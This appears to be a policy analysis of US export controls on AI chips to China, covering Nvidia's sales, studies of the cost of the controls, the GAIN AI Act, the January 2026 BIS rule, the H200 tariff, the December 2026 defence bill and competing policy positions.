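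There is no obvious sign that Nvidia's chips are improving more slowly. The company has kept releasing a new generation about every two years. Rubin, the latest, brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Eastmoney. Nvidia plans another design, Feynman, for 2028.

A slowdown too small to notice could still become expensive over time. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power per dollar would improve by 40 per cent a year if Nvidia could sell freely to China, but improves by 38 per cent under the controls. After five years, a dollar would buy 5.0 times as much computing power as at the start instead of 5.4 times, so the same amount would cost about 7 per cent more than without the controls. The research argument could therefore be right in the long run even though Nvidia's results in 2026 don't support it.

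### Studies of companies that lost Chinese customers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examines what export controls cost American companies. It compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on BIS's lists of restricted companies with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

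Their analysis of share prices covered 156 American suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. Within 20 trading days of a listing, the supplier's shares had fallen by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion in total.

Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, compared with similar companies. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them more for loans.

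The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because those customers might resell goods to listed companies or end up on a list themselves. The suppliers didn't make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

These results don't carry over well to AI chips in 2026. The suppliers lost revenue because they couldn't find other buyers, whereas Nvidia has more orders than it can fill. Most of the listings also came before the October 2022 rules, and they restricted sales to named companies instead of banning a type of chip for a whole country. The study will become more relevant if the shortage ends, because Nvidia will no longer have other buyers waiting for the chips it can't sell to China.

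Even where the results apply, they mostly measure losses to shareholders, workers and suppliers. A fall in Nvidia's share price doesn't raise what an American start-up pays for computing power. The most relevant result for deployment is that the suppliers' capital spending didn't fall significantly, which suggests they didn't give up on expansion. Crosignani and colleagues didn't include research spending among their main measures.

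The $130 billion figure often appears in arguments against the controls. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* and an article from CEPA, another Washington think tank, both draw on the New York Fed study, so they don't independently confirm its findings.

In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher compared chip companies' research spending in the two years before and after the controls. He studied the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares and used executives' statements to investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. Spending rose by an average of 68 per cent at companies affected by the October 2022 rules, and by 27 per cent at companies affected by neither those rules nor the 2019 restrictions on Huawei. After the Huawei restrictions, it rose by about 30 per cent at both affected and unaffected companies.

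Schumacher doesn't conclude that the controls encouraged research. The 2022 rules applied to AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Their research spending rose by 68 per cent, but it might have risen by 80 per cent without the controls. The study makes a collapse in research very unlikely, but it can't rule out that the controls slowed its growth.

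A better test would compare AI chip sellers that depended on China to different degrees before October 2022. If the controls held back research, it should have grown more slowly at the companies that relied most on Chinese customers. But so few companies make these chips that one successful product could decide the result.

Some supporters of the controls accept that American companies lose money. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the economists behind the New York Fed study, argues that what matters is how American companies fare against foreign competitors. That may be the right measure for national security, but it doesn't help an American AI company estimate what it will pay for chips, because American chipmakers could stay ahead of their rivals while all of them charge more.

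### Whether factories need Chinese orders

TSMC and the memory makers have to decide how much capacity to build long before they know who will use it. If the controls lead them to expect fewer orders, they may build less, and American companies could face a longer shortage. This argument is hard to test because companies don't announce the capacity they decided not to build.

TSMC doesn't appear to be limiting its expansion for lack of customers, and it made its current plans while the controls were in force. According to 郑, these include 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chipmaking and packaging and five or six in other countries, and TSMC expects to spend much more on expansion from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts that TSMC will spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, compared with $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

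Chinese orders would affect TSMC's decision to build a factory only if demand from other customers fell slightly short of making it profitable. Suppose a factory makes money if customers use at least 80 per cent of its capacity, and Chinese buyers would use 10 per cent. If other customers want all of it, the factory makes money without Chinese orders. If AI demand collapses and other customers want only half, the factory is unprofitable even with Chinese orders. Those orders make the difference only if other customers want between 70 and 80 per cent.

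That middle case could become more likely by 2028, when several of the new factories are due to be running. A supplier worried about a glut might build more today if it could count on Chinese buyers later. But it can't, even if Washington lifts every restriction, because Beijing could block the purchases, as it has before. Chinese demand would therefore encourage factory building only if both governments promised to allow the trade and suppliers believed them.

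Memory makers have more reason than TSMC to be cautious, because their industry has often built too much and then seen prices crash. But Nvidia has committed in advance to buying a lot of memory, and according to Eastmoney's transcript, it has supply agreements that last until the end of the decade. These contracts give suppliers enough confidence to build, as Chinese orders might have done.

The controls could still have contributed to the current shortage by reducing orders in 2022 and 2023, when suppliers were planning some of the factories that opened by 2026. The effect was probably small. Nvidia's revenue was about $27 billion in its 2023 financial year, less than a quarter of what it now brings in every three months. Even if the company had then expected to lose every Chinese customer, it would have cut its yearly sales forecast by perhaps $5 billion to $7 billion, and suppliers underestimated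 demand from the AI boom by far more than that.

### Chinese memory and world prices

The Chinese memory maker CXMT could in principle ease the world memory shortage, but American controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for the company to expand and improve its factories. This can hurt American server makers even if they don't buy from CXMT. If the company made more memory for Chinese phones and computers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have more to sell to everyone else.

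A shortage strengthens this argument, whereas it weakens the one about Nvidia's lost sales. When buyers are already competing for memory, losing even a small part of the supply can raise the price a great deal. If the controls keep a share *s* of the world's memory off the market, the supply and demand model used earlier for chips gives

new price ÷ old price = (1 − *s*)^(−1/(*ε* + *η*)).

The table uses two illustrative values for the combined elasticities of demand and supply.

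| *ε* + *η* | Price rise if 5% of supply is missing | Missing supply needed for prices to quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 24% |

Even with the lower elasticities, the controls alone would have had to remove about a quarter of the world's supply to cause the roughly fourfold rise in ordinary memory prices by early 2026. CXMT's missing output is very unlikely to be that large, so demand from AI servers is a much better explanation. But the controls could still have noticeably raised server prices. If memory makes up a third of a server's cost, a 29 per cent rise in memory prices would make the server about 10 per cent more expensive.

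Other American rules push memory prices in the opposite direction, because restrictions on selling HBM to China leave more of it for Nvidia and other American chip designers. But these restrictions also make ordinary memory scarcer, since Huawei now uses it in place of HBM in many of its chips. CXMT may also have to make HBM in factory space that could otherwise have produced ordinary memory.

The controls have therefore probably made HBM easier for American companies to get and ordinary memory somewhat more expensive. AI servers need both, and which effect is larger depends mainly on how much more memory CXMT could have made with better equipment. Allowing Nvidia to sell more H200s to China wouldn't change CXMT's access to that equipment, because separate rules restrict it.

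### Metals and other retaliation

China has responded to American controls by restricting its own exports. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some specialised chips and in optical equipment. According to CEPA, it continued to approve licences. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for about a year.

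Higher prices for these metals should have little effect on the cost of AI. The processors are made mostly of silicon, and the restricted metals matter more for power supplies and the optical links between servers. If an AI server contained $20 worth of them, a tenfold price increase would add $180 to the cost of a machine that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Running out would be much worse, because a data centre can't open without its power supplies and optical links, however little metal they contain. Delaying 1,000 B300s by a month would cost their owner about $5.2 million in lost rent at late November's rate of $7.19 an hour per chip. The main danger of Chinese retaliation is therefore a sudden stop in supply, which companies can guard against for a while by keeping stocks or finding other sources.

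China can also retaliate by refusing to buy American products. In 2023 it banned Micron's memory from critical infrastructure, and ITIF reports that Micron intends to stop supplying server chips to China. Losing those customers would hurt Micron if it had no other buyers, but in the current shortage it could sell the memory to American data centres instead. This form of retaliation may therefore even help companies that deploy AI.

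It's also hard to say how much of any metal shortage would be due to the chip controls. Beijing has used export restrictions in tariff disputes too, and it might have kept some of them even if Washington had never restricted AI chips.

### Licences, fees and delay

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that export licences take time and legal work, and warned that the paperwork could delay deliveries to American as well as foreign customers. The piece opposed a bill to give American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. Howell quoted David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". He gave no figures for how long licences take or what they cost.

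Nvidia's total operating expenses, which are 8 per cent of its revenue, put a rough upper limit on its compliance costs. Even if licensing made up a tenth of those expenses, which seems far too high, passing on the full cost would raise Nvidia's prices by less than 1 per cent. The burden would be heavier for smaller exporters, because they also need lawyers but have fewer sales to pay for them.

Delays could cost companies more than paperwork does, but mostly outside the United States. A company that installs chips in an American data centre doesn't need an export licence for them. If an operator abroad has to wait a month, it loses a month's rent on a chip it might rent out for four years, or about 2 per cent of its income from that chip. American-owned companies are also exempt from November's five-country licence requirement.

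Howell also argued that the controls forced American companies to spend time designing weaker chips for foreign markets, which he called "innovation in reverse". Nvidia did this with the A800, H800 and H20. The engineers could have worked on something else, but each chip was a modified version of an existing design and presumably took much less work than a new generation.

Howell's article relied heavily on there being no chip shortage. It quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that America had more than enough chips for the next couple of years. That turned out to be wrong. In a shortage, a rule that gives American buyers first refusal is more likely to help them, even if it adds some paperwork.

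The 25 per cent fee on H200 sales to China is another cost to sellers. On $2.4 billion of sales, it would be at most $600 million, about half a per cent of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* objects that the fee takes money American companies could spend on research. The fee would matter more if sales to China were larger, but Chinese buyers might then pay part of it through higher prices.

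### Chinese chipmakers as future rivals

ITIF's larger objection is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market without their strongest competitor. They can use the profits to improve their chips and later sell them in other countries. Software could make Chinese developers' move away from Nvidia hard to reverse. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, while Huawei's chips use CANN. Once Chinese developers have moved their programs to CANN, they may not switch back.

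CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes two ways Chinese companies reduce their dependence on American technology. They can "design out" an American part by buying a similar one elsewhere, or "design around" it by inventing a method that doesn't need it. Huawei's large systems are an example of designing around. ITIF notes that Huawei's CloudMatrix makes up for its weaker Ascend 910C chips by linking 384 of them to compete with an Nvidia system that has 72 Blackwells.

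Studies of earlier controls give this argument some support. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the American lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. CEPA cites another study, which found that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations. But both studies cover many industries, and most of the products involved were probably easier to replace than a leading AI chip.

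Citing Reuters, Castellano (2026) writes in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia graphics cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. That averages less than $12,000 each, under half the reported price of an H200, so many of the cards must be weaker products. Expressing interest is also not the same as placing an order, and buyers who expect to get only part of what they request have reason to ask for more than they need.

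Chinese chipmakers couldn't have taken most of that business in 2026 anyway, because SMIC's factories were full and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was scarce. Extra demand can let Huawei charge more and invest the profits, so a protected market will have its main effect later.

Castellano's firm suggests that Chinese companies could ship nine to ten million AI chips a year by 2030. But even under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, the chips Huawei makes in 2030 would have far less total computing power than those Nvidia makes in 2028. Chinese companies would probably want most of China's chips for themselves, but Beijing might send some abroad to win customers in countries where American chips are hard to get.

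The export controls shield Chinese chipmakers from American competition, but so does Beijing, which has kept out American chips that Washington was willing to sell. ITIF itself says that China wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse. If Beijing would have protected Huawei even without the controls, lifting them would win Nvidia fewer customers than ITIF hopes.

Losing foreign markets would also raise Nvidia's costs per chip only slightly. If Nvidia lost a fifth of its sales and its operating expenses stayed the same, their share of revenue would rise from about 8 to 10 per cent. It would have to raise prices by roughly 2 per cent to recover the difference.

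Nvidia might well have to cut prices rather than raise them. Its gross margin is about 75 per cent, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. If Chinese chips became good enough for customers in Brazil or Indonesia, Nvidia would have to lower its prices there or lose sales, and any chips it couldn't sell abroad would become available to American buyers. Nvidia's shareholders would lose money while American companies that deploy AI paid less, at least until lower profits led Nvidia to spend less on new designs.

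## How Washington weighs the trade-off

Both Congress and BIS have tried to make chip exports depend on whether American buyers already have enough chips. Congress dropped its version, the GAIN AI Act, in December 2025. About six weeks later, BIS adopted a looser version of the same test in the rule that made H200 sales to China possible.

### First call for American buyers

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on 9 October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who led the effort, called it "simply an American first amendment" (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). In November, Banks and five other senators, three of them Democrats, introduced it as a separate bill.

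That version, the US Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covered data centre chips above certain limits on processing performance or memory speed. The limits were low enough to include the H20. To get a licence to sell such a chip to a Chinese company, the seller would have had to certify that:

- Americans had been given first refusal. The seller had to announce the chips publicly, allow at least 15 business days for requests, and give preference to any American buyer who took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15.
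- It had no backlog of American orders for that chip, or for a comparable one made with much the same processes or supplies.
- It couldn't reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months.
- It wasn't offering foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certificate.

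The backlog condition could have been much stricter than first refusal. In late 2025 Nvidia had unsold H200s while customers were waiting for Blackwells. Under first refusal, Nvidia could have offered the H200s to American buyers and sold the rest to China. But if BIS had counted the Blackwell as a "comparable" chip, the Blackwell backlog would have stopped Nvidia from selling China even the H200s that no American buyer wanted.

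The definition of a backlog could also have made the condition very weak, because it included only orders that the seller couldn't fill within "commercially standard" lead times. If six months is standard for a Blackwell, a customer who has waited five months isn't part of a backlog. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that this wording would let regulators second-guess a company's honest forecasts, especially since a factory problem abroad could cause an unexpected backlog.

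Brookings also argued that first refusal would lower the price of American chips, because a Chinese buyer would offer less if an American could take over the deal at the last minute. Public notices would also give foreign chipmakers useful information about pending sales, although the bill limited this by letting sellers keep customers' names, prices and delivery dates private. A lower chip price would hurt Nvidia but save money for American companies that deploy AI.

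### What the cloud companies and AI developers wanted

Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and officials at Amazon's cloud business told Senate staff privately that they also supported it. Anthropic backed it, while Meta and Google took no position. This comes from a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

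Microsoft and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, so they would gain if Nvidia served them before Chinese companies. But during the debate over the bill, both were telling investors that chips weren't their main problem. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power", though he thought it might later move to chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of space or power for several years, not really of chips.

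The bill's corporate backers may have cared more about another clause, which exempted "trusted" American companies from some licence requirements when they sent chips to their own data centres in countries that weren't on the restricted list. To qualify, a company would have to keep most of its computing power in the United States, pass annual checks and have no more than 10 per cent Chinese or other restricted ownership. investingLive (2025) reported that the backers favoured this clause because it would make their work abroad easier. The November 2026 rule on rented chips later gave American-owned companies a narrower exemption of this kind in five countries.

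The cloud companies' statements in early 2026 fit the chip-shortage argument better. IFP cites Microsoft executives who said in January that demand for the company's cloud service still exceeded supply. Amazon said in February that customers would have reserved almost all its Trainium3 chips by the middle of the year. Google said that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use. Microsoft's remark is weaker evidence than Amazon's, because a lack of electricity can also limit the supply of a cloud service.

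Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in limiting their computing power, whatever its other reasons. Transformer reported that some people think Anthropic can risk annoying Nvidia because it also uses Amazon's and Google's chips.

### Why Congress dropped the bill

The White House opposed the bill early. In September 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to remove it from the defence bill. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the administration feared the bill would undermine a plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that by 20 November White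 House officials were asking members of Congress to reject it.

Nvidia also lobbied against the bill, arguing that there was no evidence of American buyers failing to get advanced chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware. Some officials thought the bill was unnecessary because the Commerce Department could already set such conditions, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The department did have that power, and BIS used it to impose similar conditions in January. But the department can withdraw its own rule without Congress, which it could not do with a law.

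The House version of the defence bill never included the measure, so the measure's supporters needed negotiators from both chambers to accept it. Jensen Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December, and within days lawmakers had left the measure out, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required the company to certify first that it had no backlog. The bill's supporters had worried about an even better chip, the B30A. MacKenzie wrote in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was developing this Blackwell-based chip for China and that it was more powerful than the H100. Trump had suggested he was open to selling a weakened Blackwell, but important cabinet members opposed it.

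### The January 2026 rule

BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 doesn't.

The rule adopted the idea behind the GAIN AI Act but left out several of its conditions.

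| | GAIN AI Act, November 2025 text | BIS rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First refusal for Americans | Yes, after public notice | No |
| American orders | No current backlog, and none foreseeable for 12 months | Exports must not delay existing or new orders, allowing for normal lead times |
| Factory capacity | No foreseeable reduction in capacity for Americans | No diversion of foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
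| Better prices for foreign buyers | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Limit on volume | None | Half of what Americans have received |
| Application without the certificate | BIS must refuse | Presumption of denial |

Exporters must also list anyone in China who will use the chips remotely, have an American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and describe how the Chinese customer will keep out military users.

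The cap compares the total processing performance of a chip sent to China with the total sent to American users since the chip first went on sale. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact figures. IFP calculated that the cap would allow about 787,500 H200s, while CNAS calculated 850,000. The estimates differ mainly because IFP assumed that Americans had bought 75 per cent of H200s and CNAS assumed 85 per cent.

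Because the cap counts past sales, it doesn't tighten during a shortage. A chip that sold well in America two years ago has a large export allowance today, even if American buyers face a long wait for its successor. The allowance can only grow, although it will grow slowly for the H200 because most American buyers now choose newer chips.

The same formula would allow far more exports if BIS applied it to newer chips. Half of the 16.6 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia might supply to the United States in 2026 would be 8.3 million, nearly twice the computing power Chinese developers are likely to have by the end of the year. CNAS warned that using the January rule as a model for Blackwells would greatly increase China's AI capacity.

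CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap at any time. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the change in a bureau press release, arguing that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The release contained no promise that Americans would pay less for chips.

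### How an import tariff became a charge on exports

The 25 per cent charge on H200 sales is separate from the BIS rule. It comes from *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a proclamation Trump signed on 14 January that placed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain AI chips. Although the tariff applies to imports, it works with the BIS rule to charge for exports.

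TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it still presumes it will deny direct shipments from Taiwan to China. The required laboratory test must also take place in the United States. Nvidia must therefore bring chips bound for China into the United States first, where they incur the tariff. Importers can often reclaim a tariff when they re-export the goods, through a refund called "drawback", but the proclamation rules this out. CNAS suggests the arrangement may be a way around the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

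The tariff shouldn't directly raise the cost of American deployment, because the White House exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and public services. It also told the Commerce Department to report on the data centre chip market by July 2026 so the president could consider changing the tariff.

The tariff also does not ensure that Nvidia will prefer American customers. If customs values an H200 at its reported Chinese price of $27,000, the charge is $6,750. Even if Nvidia pays all of it, the company keeps $20,250 per chip. Some customers with large discounts were reportedly paying $17,000 to $19,000, so selling to China could still be more profitable than selling to them.

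Sales of 850,000 chips at that price would bring the government about $5.7 billion. The administration therefore gains revenue when BIS approves a sale, even though BIS is supposed to refuse sales that make Americans wait longer for chips.

### Why the supply test is hard to apply

CNAS thought exporters could not credibly make the supply certifications while processor and memory suppliers were sold out. Washington still approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. BIS may have accepted that the chips came from Nvidia's unsold stock, or interpreted the certification requirement leniently.

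The phrase "normal lead times" leaves room for leniency. Suppose an American customer would wait 30 weeks for a Blackwell without the Chinese order and 33 weeks with it, so the sale causes a three-week delay. If BIS considers any wait of up to 40 weeks normal during a shortage, the exporter can still certify that there is no delay.

Read strictly, the certification about delays would be very hard to meet. It covers every advanced chip the exporter makes, including, as IFP points out, gaming chips. If using memory for H200s delayed an American gamer's graphics card, Nvidia couldn't truthfully sign it.

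The test may also only partly cover the scarcest input, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The second certification refers to "foundry capacity", and a foundry normally means a company such as TSMC that makes processors to other firms' designs. IFP notes that the legal definition of an advanced chip includes some memory, such as HBM. But an exporter could argue that SK Hynix and Micron aren't foundries because they design and make their own memory.

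Even with clearer wording, BIS would need information that companies keep private. IFP proposes asking each exporter for its stock of chips, its outstanding orders, delivery times over the past two years, and the prices it has offered American and Chinese customers over the past six months.

The most important question about new chips is which customer would get a wafer slot that Nvidia gave up. Nvidia knows its own orders, but it can't answer that. BIS would have to ask TSMC and the memory makers, which have little reason to give an answer that would lose a large customer a sale.

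BIS could manage this work if it wanted to. It expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough to examine individually. It also gave itself the power to check exporters' statements by any method it considers appropriate. IFP suggests that missing information should count against approval, and CNAS also wants exporters to carry the burden of proof. Without such a rule, exporters benefit from incomplete evidence.

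The certifications protect only chips for use in the United States. An American cloud provider that can't get Blackwells for a data centre in Ireland has no claim under the rule, although IFP notes that a foreign site might count if it serves users in America. Buyers in allied countries have no protection either.

### The defence bill of December 2026

In 2026 lawmakers again tried to pass chip controls through the annual defence bill, this time with much better prospects. By July they were moving to add three export-control bills to it, and Beijing had denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the bills the last approval they needed on 3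 December.

A senior House Republican released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December. The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate must also pass it before it goes to the president.

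| Bill | Main effect | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress power over advanced chip exports | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track their chips, to catch smuggling | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the defence bill, in a softer form |
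| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export-control law to chips used over the internet | Not one of the three bills added, but the defence bill would require licences for remote access |

Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council and favours strict controls, gave the account of the remote-access provision. He told Shepardson and Freifeld that the softened MATCH Act would still ban American technology in several important machines that foreign companies can now sell to China.

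The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change in mood mainly to the Senate's questioning of Huang, whom Nvidia had by then rehired. Senators asked whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. They also asked about a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, an accusation China has denied. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Lawmakers had been working on the bills for months, but suspicion of Nvidia seems to have advanced them more than any new evidence about chip prices or waiting times.

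The Blackwell ban would change little for American buyers at first, because Nvidia can't sell Blackwells to China now. It would mainly stop the administration from allowing such sales, for example as part of a trade deal. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats had pressed Trump on chip controls around his September meeting with Xi Jinping. H200 sales could still be approved case by case, so the ban wouldn't settle the dispute over whether making older chips for China reduces the supply of newer ones for Americans.

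Tracking chips could free up some supply for other buyers, since smuggled chips come from the same factories as everyone else's. If tracking halved smuggling from its 2025 rate, other buyers could get up to about 240,000 more H100-equivalents a year. That is about 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, which would barely affect the price of renting chips.

The MATCH Act could do more to slow China, but the effect would take several years because Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have. It might also raise American costs if it kept Chinese memory makers from expanding during a world shortage. The requirement to license remote access would repeat much of what BIS did in November, but as a law it would be harder to reverse. It would also resolve doubts about whether BIS has the power to regulate rented chips.

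### Four positions and what they assume

CNAS calls strong chip export controls the surest way for the United States to lead in AI, and McGuire and Feith hold similar views. CNAS accepts that America's lead would still grow if American computing power tripled each year while chip exports to China stayed fixed. It opposes the sales anyway, because the chips would make China stronger than it would be without them and might let Chinese companies sell AI services to other countries.

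**One position is that the US should sell older chips to keep China dependent and earn revenue.** Sacks argues that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips matters more than limiting sales, according to Transformer. Kessler defends the H200 decision on similar grounds. Nvidia supports these sales and profits from them, though it would also like to sell newer chips.

One approach is to serve American buyers first. Senator Banks, Microsoft and Amazon backed it in the GAIN AI Act, which allows chip exports once American demand is met. Banks's own position goes further, since he also leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, which bans exports of a class of chips regardless of American demand.

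**One argument for loosening the rules is that transformative AI isn't near.** Transformative AI means systems powerful enough to remake the economy or the military balance. If they are decades away, a lead of a few months today matters little, while Chinese chipmakers have time to grow because the controls shield them from American competition. Nvidia came close to this view when it said Biden's AI Diffusion Rule was based on "doomer science fiction". Brookings doesn't forecast when such AI will arrive, but it opposes the GAIN AI Act on long-term grounds. It expects China to have enormous supplies of both electricity and computing power in a decade, and would prefer that Washington focus on energy, skilled engineers and innovation.

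| Position | Chip supply | Effect of compute on progress | Chinese substitution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | Not decisive, since even spare chips help China | Large | Slow and incomplete | The next few years matter most |
| Sell older chips | Large enough to serve both countries | Older chips won't let China take the lead | American sales can slow it | Dependence has years to develop |
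| Americans first | Limited, so Chinese orders displace American ones | Americans can put the chips to good use | Not decisive | Restrictions should last as long as the shortage |
| Loosen | Can grow, or matters less than electricity | A lead of a few months has little value | Controls speed it up | Transformative AI is far off |

The case for denying chips depends most on how well China can replace them. The estimated delay of two to six months would shrink to two or three weeks if China replaced enough of the lost chips that it would have only 10 percent more computing power without the controls. Few people would accept a serious economic cost for so short a delay. More chips for Americans wouldn't change CNAS's verdict, because CNAS is concerned with what China can do.

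Selling older chips can make Chinese developers dependent on them only if Beijing lets the chips in, and it has blocked most H200s. CNAS suspects that Beijing wants to keep the option to cut off American imports once its own industry no longer needs them. If so, selling more chips would give China computing power for a few years without creating lasting dependence. The argument for selling older chips would look stronger if Beijing admitted them and Chinese developers kept writing their software for Nvidia's platform even after Huawei could supply enough chips.

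The argument for putting American buyers first holds only while chips are scarce. If electricity limits American deployment more than chip supply does by 2028, selling China chips that Americans cannot power would no longer raise the cost of that deployment. Supporters who still opposed the sale would have to argue that it helped China too much, which is the argument for denying China chips.

The argument for loosening controls depends most on timing, but its supporters need more than a belief that transformative AI is probably far away. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives while the controls still give America a useful lead, *V* the value of that lead if it does, and *C* the long-run cost of the controls. The controls are worth keeping if

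*p* × *V* > *C*.

If the lead would be worth ten times the cost of the controls, the controls are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. Someone who puts *p* at 20 per cent should therefore support the controls, even though they think transformative AI will probably come too late for the lead to matter. Loosening them makes sense only if *p* is very low, *V* is small or *C* is high. *V* could plausibly be small if the controls delay China by only a few weeks, and *C* would be high if the controls helped Huawei take markets that American companies would otherwise have kept.

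The positions lead to different decisions about particular chips.

| Position | Unsold H200s | New H200s during a shortage | Blackwells during a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny chips | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sell older chips | Sell | Sell | Refuse |
| Americans first | Sell if no American wants them | Refuse | Refuse |
| Loosen | Sell | Sell | Sell |

Supporters of three of the four positions would refuse to sell China Blackwells during a shortage, for different reasons. That may partly explain why Congress agreed more easily on a Blackwell ban than on a rule for the H200. The agreement could weaken if the shortage ended within the ban's 18 months, because those who mainly want to protect American buyers would have less reason to renew it.
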